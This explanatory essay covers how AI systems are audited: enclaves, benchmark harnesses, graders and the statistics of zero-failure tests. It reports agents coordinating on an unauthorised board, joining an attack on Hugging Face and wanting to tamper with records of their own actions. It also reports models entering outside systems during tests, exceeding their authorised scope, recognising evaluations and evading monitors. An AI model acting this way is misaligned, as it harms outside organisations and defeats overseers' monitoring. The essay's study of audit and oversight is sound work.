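The method uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what is running inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that allow anyone to recognise the chip's signature. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, an audit proceeds as follows:

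1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its data.
2. The enclave starts from a published software package and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip measures the package by computing its hash, then signs the hash together with the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compare the hash with that of the package they expected.
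4. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test program and data, so that only the enclave can open them. Neither sees the other's material.
5. The enclave computes hashes of the model, program and data. It runs the test in an isolated area, where neither the test program nor the model can tamper with the measurements, and produces a single overall result.
6. The chip signs a statement that links these hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

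Under this design, when the developer later loads a model for customers in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log and stops if it finds no match. Each answer then comes with a signed statement identifying the model that produced it and giving the model's audit result.

A hash is useful only if people know which software it represents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders must be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise they know that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does.

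Cost was a serious obstacle for Schnabl and colleagues, whose enclaves could not use graphics chips, the processors that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips support enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the performance overhead below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

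Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress their model. The compressed version scored 51.4% in the enclave, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on a graphics chip. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could process at once. Their system can prove that the compressed model was made from the original, but whether testing the compressed model is a good enough substitute for testing the original is a matter of opinion.

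Larger models need many chips working together. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), enclaves on graphics chips did not yet support this. The Google DeepMind pilot that Trask and colleagues describe used one chip to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the nonprofit Miles Brundage founded, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a separate set of private prompts.

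The pilot kept AVERI's prompts secret from Google and Google's model secret from AVERI, but it depended heavily on Google. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, a limitation AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders also could not independently reproduce the operating system builds. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the auditee helped verify the evidence about itself. Trask and colleagues disclose all these limitations and plan to revisit them. They found that legal agreements and code review caused more delay than the computing.

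Even a complete system of this kind would require trust in the chip's manufacturer. If the secrets in the chip leak, someone could forge its signature. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for example by interfering with how a computer addresses its memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which result to trust. Repeating the audit makes the result harder to fake but gives an attacker more chances to steal the model or the test data, since breaking one enclave would be enough.

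Most customers cannot yet use cryptographic attestation to check which model is answering them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, in a form outsiders can verify. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's main service for running Gemini models did not offer this, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had documented nothing similar.

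### Scores that depend on the harness

Proving that a test ran as described does not establish what its result means. A score may depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of game-like environments with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives all models the same minimal set-up and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. This shows how models compare under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with memory features that its developer designed for it. For Astra, these features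 preserved hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

The two published scores also came from different settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure was the best of six results for its harness. An auditor could certify any figure in the table, but could not certify that Astra "scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the harness and effort setting.

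The missing details caused confusion almost at once. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had published the same comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. The effect of the harness was already known, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, was about GPT-5.6 Sol.

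### Correct scores from a faulty test

A score can meet all four conditions even if the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A program marks each solution by running tests on the model's code, so an auditor can recompute a score exactly. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts independently checked each problem, and it became a standard measure of progress.

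In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

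The audit covered only problems that the model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems are still about a sixth of the 500, a large share when the best models score around 80%.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problem descriptions, which indicated that the models had seen them in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so an accurately calculated score might understate or overstate the model's programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

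If an auditor certified a model's SWE-bench Verified score in 2025, it is still a fact that the model passed that proportion of the tests. Certifying that the model could solve the same proportion of real programming problems would have been wrong. Under the IAASB's standard, a practitioner must refuse work if they know of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for the work's purpose. Since February 2026, an auditor asked to confirm this score as evidence of programming skill would have good reason to refuse.

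### Outcomes labelled by an AI grader

Nobody can read thousands of long logs quickly, so testers often have another AI model label the outcomes. If this grader labels none of 1,000 runs as out of scope, an auditor can certify that this version of the grader, with these instructions, gave no run that label. The claim that no run was out of scope also depends on the grader being right. Cryptographic attestation has the same limit. In one of the tests that Schnabl and colleagues ran in an enclave, a program classified answers as toxic or not, and the chip's signature could confirm the program's output but not its accuracy.

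A second auditor can check the count by counting the saved labels again. Labeling the runs again might give a different count, because the grader could label a borderline run differently. The certificate should therefore refer to the saved labels and identify the grader by version and instructions.

OpenAI used graders in its SWE-bench audit to look for memorised answers. One model questioned the others for up to 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much each answer revealed. For cases rated "strong", another judge checked that the questioner had not given the answer away, and people then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published. These checks were a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but they would not find memorised answers that the first judge had missed. Missed cases are the main concern for Claim A, where the count is zero, so the auditor has to read a sample of the runs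 that the grader passed. If the auditor uses the errors in that sample to correct the count for all 1,000 runs, the result is an estimate.

### When the records show no incidents

An auditor can state as fact that no incidents occurred only if the records are complete. An auditor who reads an empty incident register can certify that it contained no entries on a certain date, but an incident might be missing because nobody noticed it, nobody reported it or somebody deleted it. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common mistakes in arguments about safety.

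*AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American companies, requires financial auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces or the company's controls over them. Auditors often start with a different source and check whether everything in it also appears in the company's records.

An AI auditor can check a developer's records against other sources. If the system that schedules computing jobs shows 1,012 runs of the agent and the developer has supplied 1,000 logs, the developer has to account for the other 12. The auditor can also compare the incident register with customer complaints and network records, or arrange a harmless breach of the rules to see whether anyone records it. Brundage and colleagues also propose random sampling of logs, an independent account of how the company used its computing power, and protected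 channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Completeness matters for test scores as well. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one developer had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. That score could be accurate, but readers would need to know about the other 26 versions to interpret it.

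### When a finding expires

A correct finding that the agent's logs contained no out-of-scope action on 6 November will stay true, but it may become useless to a customer a week later if the developer gives the agent access to email. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each certification to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system.

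They would also have the certification lapse or drop to a lower level after a "material" change, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. Deciding whether a change is material would bring judgement back into the certificate. Under a stricter rule, the certificate would stop applying to the current product whenever any listed hash or setting changed. Anyone could apply that rule, but even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would trigger it. The stricter rule is better for a strict certificate, because a separate report can explain why the auditor considers a particular change harmless.

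### Claim A as a certificate

Developers already publish claims that resemble Claim A. OpenAI announced that in a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope, GPT-6 Astra did so "in 0% of cases", compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. To certify this claim, an auditor would also have to state how many cases there were, how authorised scope was defined, how the cases were labelled, and whether Astra also ran without those safeguards.

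For the agent in Claim A, a certificate could read:

> We examined the logs of 1,000 test runs that the developer carried out between 2 and 6 November 2026 on build 7.3 of its agent. Annex 1 contains the system prompt, tools, settings and harness, and the hash we computed of the model's weights. The record of each run shows the same hash and settings. On 26 October 2026, before the tests began, we and the developer agreed on the tasks and on the list of permitted systems, files and commands in Annex 2. An action is out of scope if it involves a system, file or command that is not on the list for that task. We compared every action in the logs with these lists, using the program in Annex 3 and no AI grader, and found no out-of-scope action. The developer's scheduling system shows 1,000 runs of this build on these tasks between those dates, and we received a log for each. We did not watch the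 runs. We relied on the developer's statement that its scheduling records are complete, that its records identify the build correctly and that its software logged every action. This certificate applies only to these runs. It does not apply to the agent after any change to an item in Annex 1. We express no opinion on how often the agent will act out of scope in other runs, or on whether its safeguards are adequate.

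## What remains expert opinion

The certificate for Claim A does not cover whether the agent's safeguards are adequate, which is what many relying parties most want to know. Claim D, that the safeguards are adequate, needs expert opinion. Such an opinion rests on judgement, so competent people could dispute it on the same evidence. An auditor may give one, but readers need to know what it is based on and what the auditor meant by "adequate".

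### Opinion, estimate, preference and guesswork

Suppose the agent has two safeguards. A filter blocks commands that are not on the customer's permitted list, and an alert tells the customer's staff when this happens. Four people comment on them:

- A statistician calculates from test results that the filter misses fewer than one forbidden command in 200. This is an estimate, which another statistician could recalculate.
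- A customer would put up with any number of false alarms to avoid losing a single file. This is a preference, and no evidence about the agent could prove it wrong.
- A salesman who has not seen the test results thinks the safeguards are probably fine. This is a guess, even if he turns out to be right.
- A security engineer has studied the results, knows how similar filters have failed, and explains why this one should hold up. This is an expert opinion. Another engineer might disagree because they consider a different kind of failure more likely.

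The engineer's opinion may also contain a preference. Calling the safeguards "adequate" implies that the remaining losses are acceptable, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that for the customer. The auditor should therefore say who set the acceptable level of loss.

A count of expert opinions is a fact about what the experts believe. Anthropic published a report in February 2026 on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act autonomously in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. An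 auditor could certify the counts from before and after those changes, but METR's view that such a survey would not reliably detect worrying new capabilities is an opinion.

### Where judgement enters an audit

An auditor examining Claim D must first choose criteria for "adequate." The word could mean that the safeguards match common industry practice, comply with the developer's policy, or keep expected losses below a certain sum. Suppose the parties settle on three requirements: the filter must block at least 99% of forbidden commands in an agreed test, an alert must reach a person within five minutes, and the customer must be able to stop the agent at any time. An auditor can check each of these. But somebody had to decide on 99% instead of 99.9%, and a critic might object that none of the requirements helps a customer recover deleted files.

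The auditor also has to decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. A developer may run preview versions for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who correctly reports that the public agent has a working filter could still give a misleading picture if the developer's own staff use a version without one. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination.

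How much effort a test should put into getting the best performance from a model is another matter of judgement. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered it plausible that a very expensive set-up, such as one that took a consensus of 1,000 attempts, could make the model reliable at many hour-long software tasks. METR classed this as a minor issue because the set-up was impractical and the resulting ability would probably still be far too low for sabotage. The two sides differed over how much effort to include, and neither had made a factual mistake.

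Even a thorough test may not represent real use. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 was over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic argued that it had largely dealt with such problems by generating new scenarios for each run. METR expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial anyway, and wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and whether it changed the models' behaviour. For the agent in Claim D, the auditor would have to judge whether a tidy test folder is similar enough to a customer's shared drive, with its duplicate files and forgotten contracts.

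Deciding whether safeguards are enough involves weighing them against the harm they are meant to prevent. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. An auditor with access to the records could certify the 10% figure, but deciding whether 10% is enough requires judging what other precautions would catch a failure and how much damage the failure could do before it was caught.

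Finally, the auditor may have to combine these judgements into one risk rating. There is no accepted formula for this, so two auditors who agree that the filter is strong and the alerts are slow may still rate the overall risk differently.

### What METR counted and what it inferred

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, contains both factual findings and expert opinion. OpenAI's agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

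The number of agents is close to a plain fact, because another investigator could repeat the search that produced it. OpenAI searched its records for transcripts that mentioned the board and found 1,196, with 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether the set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

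Some of METR's other figures depend heavily on definitions. Using an AI classifier, METR found clear evidence that at least 20% of the agents it checked wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

METR is giving an opinion about motive when it says the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than a wish to steal answers. Good evidence supports this opinion. The agents wrote about their aims as they worked, and many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer.

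Other explanations could account for part of the same behaviour. The agents sent each other requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. An agent that joined because another asked it to might have had no particular interest in the scorer. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but investigating this was outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

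Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis. METR was therefore less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people could investigate by hand. These weaknesses affect the conclusion about motive more than the number of agents, which came from a text search.

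Readers also need to account for the developer's influence. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR changed some emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. It also discloses that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader can reasonably give more weight to the report's counts than to its adjectives.

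METR expressed no opinion on OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the scope of the investigation. One investigator wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, but she marked her opinions as personal and not those of her employer or fellow investigators. Readers can therefore easily distinguish her beliefs from METR's conclusions.

### How METR words agreement and doubt

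METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a reviewer can accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. For each claim, METR judges whether Anthropic has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. It grades problems as minor, significant or critical, and reserves "critical" for those likely to affect the report's key conclusion.

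For Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It rated the information as sufficient but found significant issues in the reasoning. It was "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR (2026) adds that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence it would not have had on the day of release.

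METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) also warns that METR's opinion does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate, but would omit most of what METR found.

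METR also discloses in its reviews what it could not check. In 2025 it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model and its training, then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication and "did not notice substantial inconsistencies". It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models.

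These enquiries were still useful. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

METR also discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. Readers might therefore never have seen an unfavourable opinion, although the veto does not make the published one wrong. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer's control to redactions.

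### What would make a "low" rating checkable

Risk ratings are difficult to compare over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", so the category evidently covers a range of risk levels. In June 2026, Anthropic summarised alignment risk as "low" in a document covering Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had assessed Fable 5's risk as "very low". The June rating may have been intended mainly for Mythos 5, but the wording does not make this clear. METR's 2025 review is similarly inconsistent, agreeing in one place that the risk is "low" and in another that it is "very low".

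Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

To check the "low" misalignment risk in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, an auditor would need to know:

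- which harms the rating covers
- which versions of the model, which users and what period it applies to
- what separates "low" from "very low" and from the next level up
- how hard the testers must try to elicit dangerous behaviour
- what evidence would force the company to change the rating.

As METR complained, the Opus 4.6 report did not give even a rough sense of what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with Anthropic's claim that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. METR called this a minor issue, but it matters a good deal to an auditor, who cannot confirm a rating by checking the results if no result would count against it.

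Defining each rating by a list of conditions would be more practical than defining it as a range of probabilities. An auditor would have trouble testing a range against events, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the annual probability is one in 100 or one in 10,000. With a list, a company could, for example, rate the risk as "low" only if the model fails certain tasks that sabotage would require, the company's monitors detect a stated share of planted incidents, and no other major AI developer uses the model at scale. METR asked Anthropic to restore a condition like the last one, which Anthropic had included in its 2025 report.

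An auditor could check these conditions largely as matters of fact. Whether they justify the word "low" would still be a matter of opinion, but critics could identify which condition they considered too weak.

### Opinions that contain reservations

Once Claim D has criteria, an auditor can use the accountants' forms of opinion to express reservations. Take the three requirements for the agent's filter, alerts and stop control:

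- **Qualified opinion.** The filter and the stop control work, but alerts sent at weekends wait until Monday. The auditor could write: "Except for the delay to weekend alerts, in our opinion the safeguards met the criteria in Annex 1."
- **Adverse opinion.** The developer switched off the filter for most customers, and the stop control often failed. The auditor could write: "In our opinion, the safeguards did not meet the criteria."
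- **Disclaimer of opinion.** The developer refused to show the auditor the settings that customers actually use. The auditor could write: "We could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion, and we do not express one."

METR's grades do not correspond to these forms, because METR also grades the argument for a claim. It can "agree" with a claim despite finding a "significant issue" in the argument, because it defines such an issue as one that does not affect the key conclusion.

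In accounting, an auditor who lacks evidence gives a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, depending on how much the missing evidence could affect. An adverse opinion requires evidence that something is wrong. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless cite an international auditing standard, ISA 705, to support their proposal that auditors draw "adverse inferences" from an unjustified refusal of access. An auditor who is refused access to the agent's settings should disclaim an opinion and report the refusal prominently. An insurer may then assume the worst, but the auditor will not have claimed that anything is wrong.

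### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in access, duration and what the auditor takes for granted.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor assumes | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Queries to several versions of one system, with some non-public information, over a few weeks or months | The company's statements are largely true | The auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks |
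| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, internal documents and interviews with staff, over at least several months | The sampled areas are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release gate |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything, over several years | The monitoring works, and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
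| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous verification, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has used a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The proposal gives rough cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, it forecast that AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of the year and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

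AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in accounting, and its sample conclusion has the same negative form. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an engagement as short as AAL-1 would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. AAL-3 is closer to reasonable assurance, since it indicates that a conclusion is highly likely to be true. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and has no accounting equivalent.

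The two systems measure different things. Accountants grade the risk of a wrong conclusion about whatever subject the parties have chosen, however narrow. After two weeks' work, an accountant might give reasonable assurance that the agent's filter was switched on for every customer on 6 November. The AALs also depend on how much of the company the auditor examined and what sort of deception the auditor could have detected, so this narrow finding would be hard to place among them, even though it is well supported. A reader could not learn from the words "reasonable assurance" whether the auditor had seen the model's weights or only sent it questions.

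None of the sample conclusions is that a company's safeguards are adequate. They become more certain at higher levels, but they mostly concern what the company did. More access would help an auditor establish whether the agent's filter was on and how often it failed, but the auditor would still need criteria for how many failures are acceptable. Even an AAL-4 audit could not settle Claim D without such criteria.

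### Can an auditor give assurance that an AI system is safe?

Some people doubt that auditors can yet give an assurance opinion on AI safety at all. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An assurance opinion requires suitable criteria.
2. Frontier AI has no agreed criteria for adequate safety.
3. So nobody can yet give an assurance opinion that a frontier AI system is adequately safe.

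The first premise is a sensible rule from the accounting standards. If two auditors disagree about whether the agent is "safe" and neither has defined the word, they may be answering different questions.

Good evidence also supports the second premise. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes the independent audits of very large online platforms required by the European Union's Digital Services Act. The European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Audit firms could check whether platforms had followed their procedures, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because they had few criteria for doing so. The firms had to construct their own criteria from the text of the law and internal tests of sufficiency.

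But the conclusion does not quite follow, because the standards require suitable criteria, which the whole field need not agree on. Brown explains that ISAE 3000 allows both established criteria from recognised bodies and criteria developed for a single engagement, though the practitioner has to work harder to show that the latter are suitable. An auditor could therefore give an opinion on whether the agent's safeguards met the three written requirements.

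Auditors can assess a developer against its own safety policy. The criteria already exist, so the audit can start at once. However, the policy may be weak, and it may contain phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" that auditors must use their own judgment to interpret. They should therefore call the result an opinion on compliance with the policy.

Another reply is to narrow the subject. Brown gives the example of hiring software. An auditor cannot assess the claim that it is "fair", but can assess whether it selects people from different demographic groups at rates within a defined tolerance. But someone has to choose the narrower claim. A developer could commission favourable opinions on ten small matters and none on the matter that worried its engineers. Narrow opinions are most useful when a regulator, customer or insurer has helped to choose the subjects.

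A third reply is to build better criteria before offering assurance. This would produce the most comparable results, but it could take years, and customers are buying AI agents now. Waiting would also keep people from gaining some of the practical experience they need to write good criteria.

In the meantime, experts can give opinions that are not assurance, as METR does. They need to explain their reasoning because they have no agreed standard to cite. For Claim D, the most defensible course is to give assurance on the written requirements and put any view on whether they are demanding enough in a separate expert opinion.

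The same dispute extends to whether AI needs its own assurance levels. Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits algorithms and trains auditors, argues that existing standards already cover independence, evidence, reporting and different levels of opinion. In Brown's view, redesigning them would waste time and might produce something weaker. Brown wants the field to focus on criteria, on training people in both auditing and AI, and on guidance for systems whose output varies, such as how many runs make a sufficient sample.

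Brundage and colleagues argue for AI-specific levels because the accounting terms leave out facts that matter greatly for AI, especially the auditor's access to the model and ability to detect deception. They are right that readers need this information, but an auditor can supply it without a new scale of opinions. For the agent, the auditor could give an ordinary limited or reasonable assurance opinion on the three requirements. The auditor could also state that the work took two months, that the team members saw customers' actual settings but only a sample of the logs, and that they assumed the developer was not hiding anything.

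## From test results to estimated behaviour

An auditor can certify that 1,000 runs of the agent were clean, or give assurance that its filter met a written requirement, without saying how often the agent will act out of scope in other runs. Insurers and customers care mostly about those other runs, so someone has to estimate their failure rate from the recorded runs. The estimate may be wrong even if every count is right, because the same agent could have behaved differently in another 1,000 runs.

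### The upper limit behind Claim B

The 0.3% in Claim B is the upper limit that 1,000 clean runs place on the agent's failure rate on similar tasks. To find such a limit, a statistician looks for the highest failure rate at which a clean test would still not be very surprising:

1. Let p be the probability that the agent acts out of scope in one run. The probability that a run is clean is then 1 − p.
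2. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about another, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. Statisticians usually treat an outcome with a probability below 5% as surprising, so the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

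For 1,000 runs, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. People often misread the limit as a 95% probability that the agent's true rate is lower, but calculating that probability also requires judging how likely the various failure rates were before the test.

The 5% is a convention. An auditor who accepts only a 1% chance of being misled would use 4.6/n instead, which raises the limit for the same 1,000 runs to 0.46%.

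Even at the lower of these limits, 0.3%, an agent that customers give 10 million tasks a day would take 30,000 out-of-scope actions daily. To show by this method that the agent takes no more than ten a day, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs.

A single failure would also undermine Claim B. The upper limit for one failure in 1,000 runs is about 0.47%, and the developer would need about 1,600 runs with only one failure to bring the limit back to 0.3%. The formula is valid only if the developer discloses every batch, including any it might be tempted to discard and rerun because of a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 1,000 runs without a failure, so over ten batches it has a 40% chance of producing at least one such batch.

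### When 1,000 runs are worth fewer

Suppose the 1,000 runs consisted of 100 scenarios, each run ten times. An agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, so a tenth repeat adds less information than a new scenario would. Statisticians describe how similar the repeats are with a correlation, which is 0 if repeats of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all repeats of a scenario turn out the same way.

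The usual correction divides the number of runs by the "design effect", which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m repeats with a correlation of ρ. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 runs then count as about 182 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

A test with no failures provides no information about the correlation. Every run had the same outcome, so the auditor cannot tell an agent that is safe everywhere from one that is safe only in these 100 scenarios. The auditor has to estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as tests in which earlier versions failed. The correction is also approximate. A beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate, puts the limit at about 1.0% for the same correlation. Statisticians could reasonably disagree about which figure to use, but they would not accept 0.3%.

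The developer could have avoided most of this problem by running 1,000 different scenarios once each. The scenarios would have to differ in more than the names of the files, or the results would still be correlated.

An imperfect grader also raises the limit. If it detects only 80% of out-of-scope actions, a limit of 0.3% on detected actions becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375% for all out-of-scope actions. The table shows how these problems affect Claim B.

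| Assumptions about the 1,000 clean runs | 95% upper limit | Possible events in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, perfect grader | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Independent runs, grader misses a fifth of events | 0.375% | 37,500 |
| 100 scenarios run ten times, correlation 0.5, perfect grader | About 1.6% | About 160,000 |
| The same, and the grader misses a fifth of events | About 2% | About 200,000 |
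| 100 scenarios run ten times, correlation 1, perfect grader | About 3% | About 300,000 |

The grader's miss rate is an estimate. Suppose testers plant 50 out-of-scope actions in a set of logs and the grader finds 40. The miss rate in this test is 20%, but the result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 11% to 33%. At 33%, the limit in the second row of the table would be 0.45%. Real events may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

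The correction assumes that the grader's misses are unrelated to how the model behaves. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that models that attacked outsiders during simulated cybersecurity tasks explicitly considered the harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. A monitor that looked for such reasoning would have missed the rest. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour of its model Claude Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model had written down a mistaken justification for it. A grader may therefore do well on planted examples and still miss most failures of this kind.

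Sometimes the grader is never given the relevant logs. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, that it had overlooked a set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incident of similar or worse severity. Correcting the first search for grader error would not have revealed the fourth incident, because Anthropic had left that set of transcripts out of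 the search.

### Ten runs out of 122

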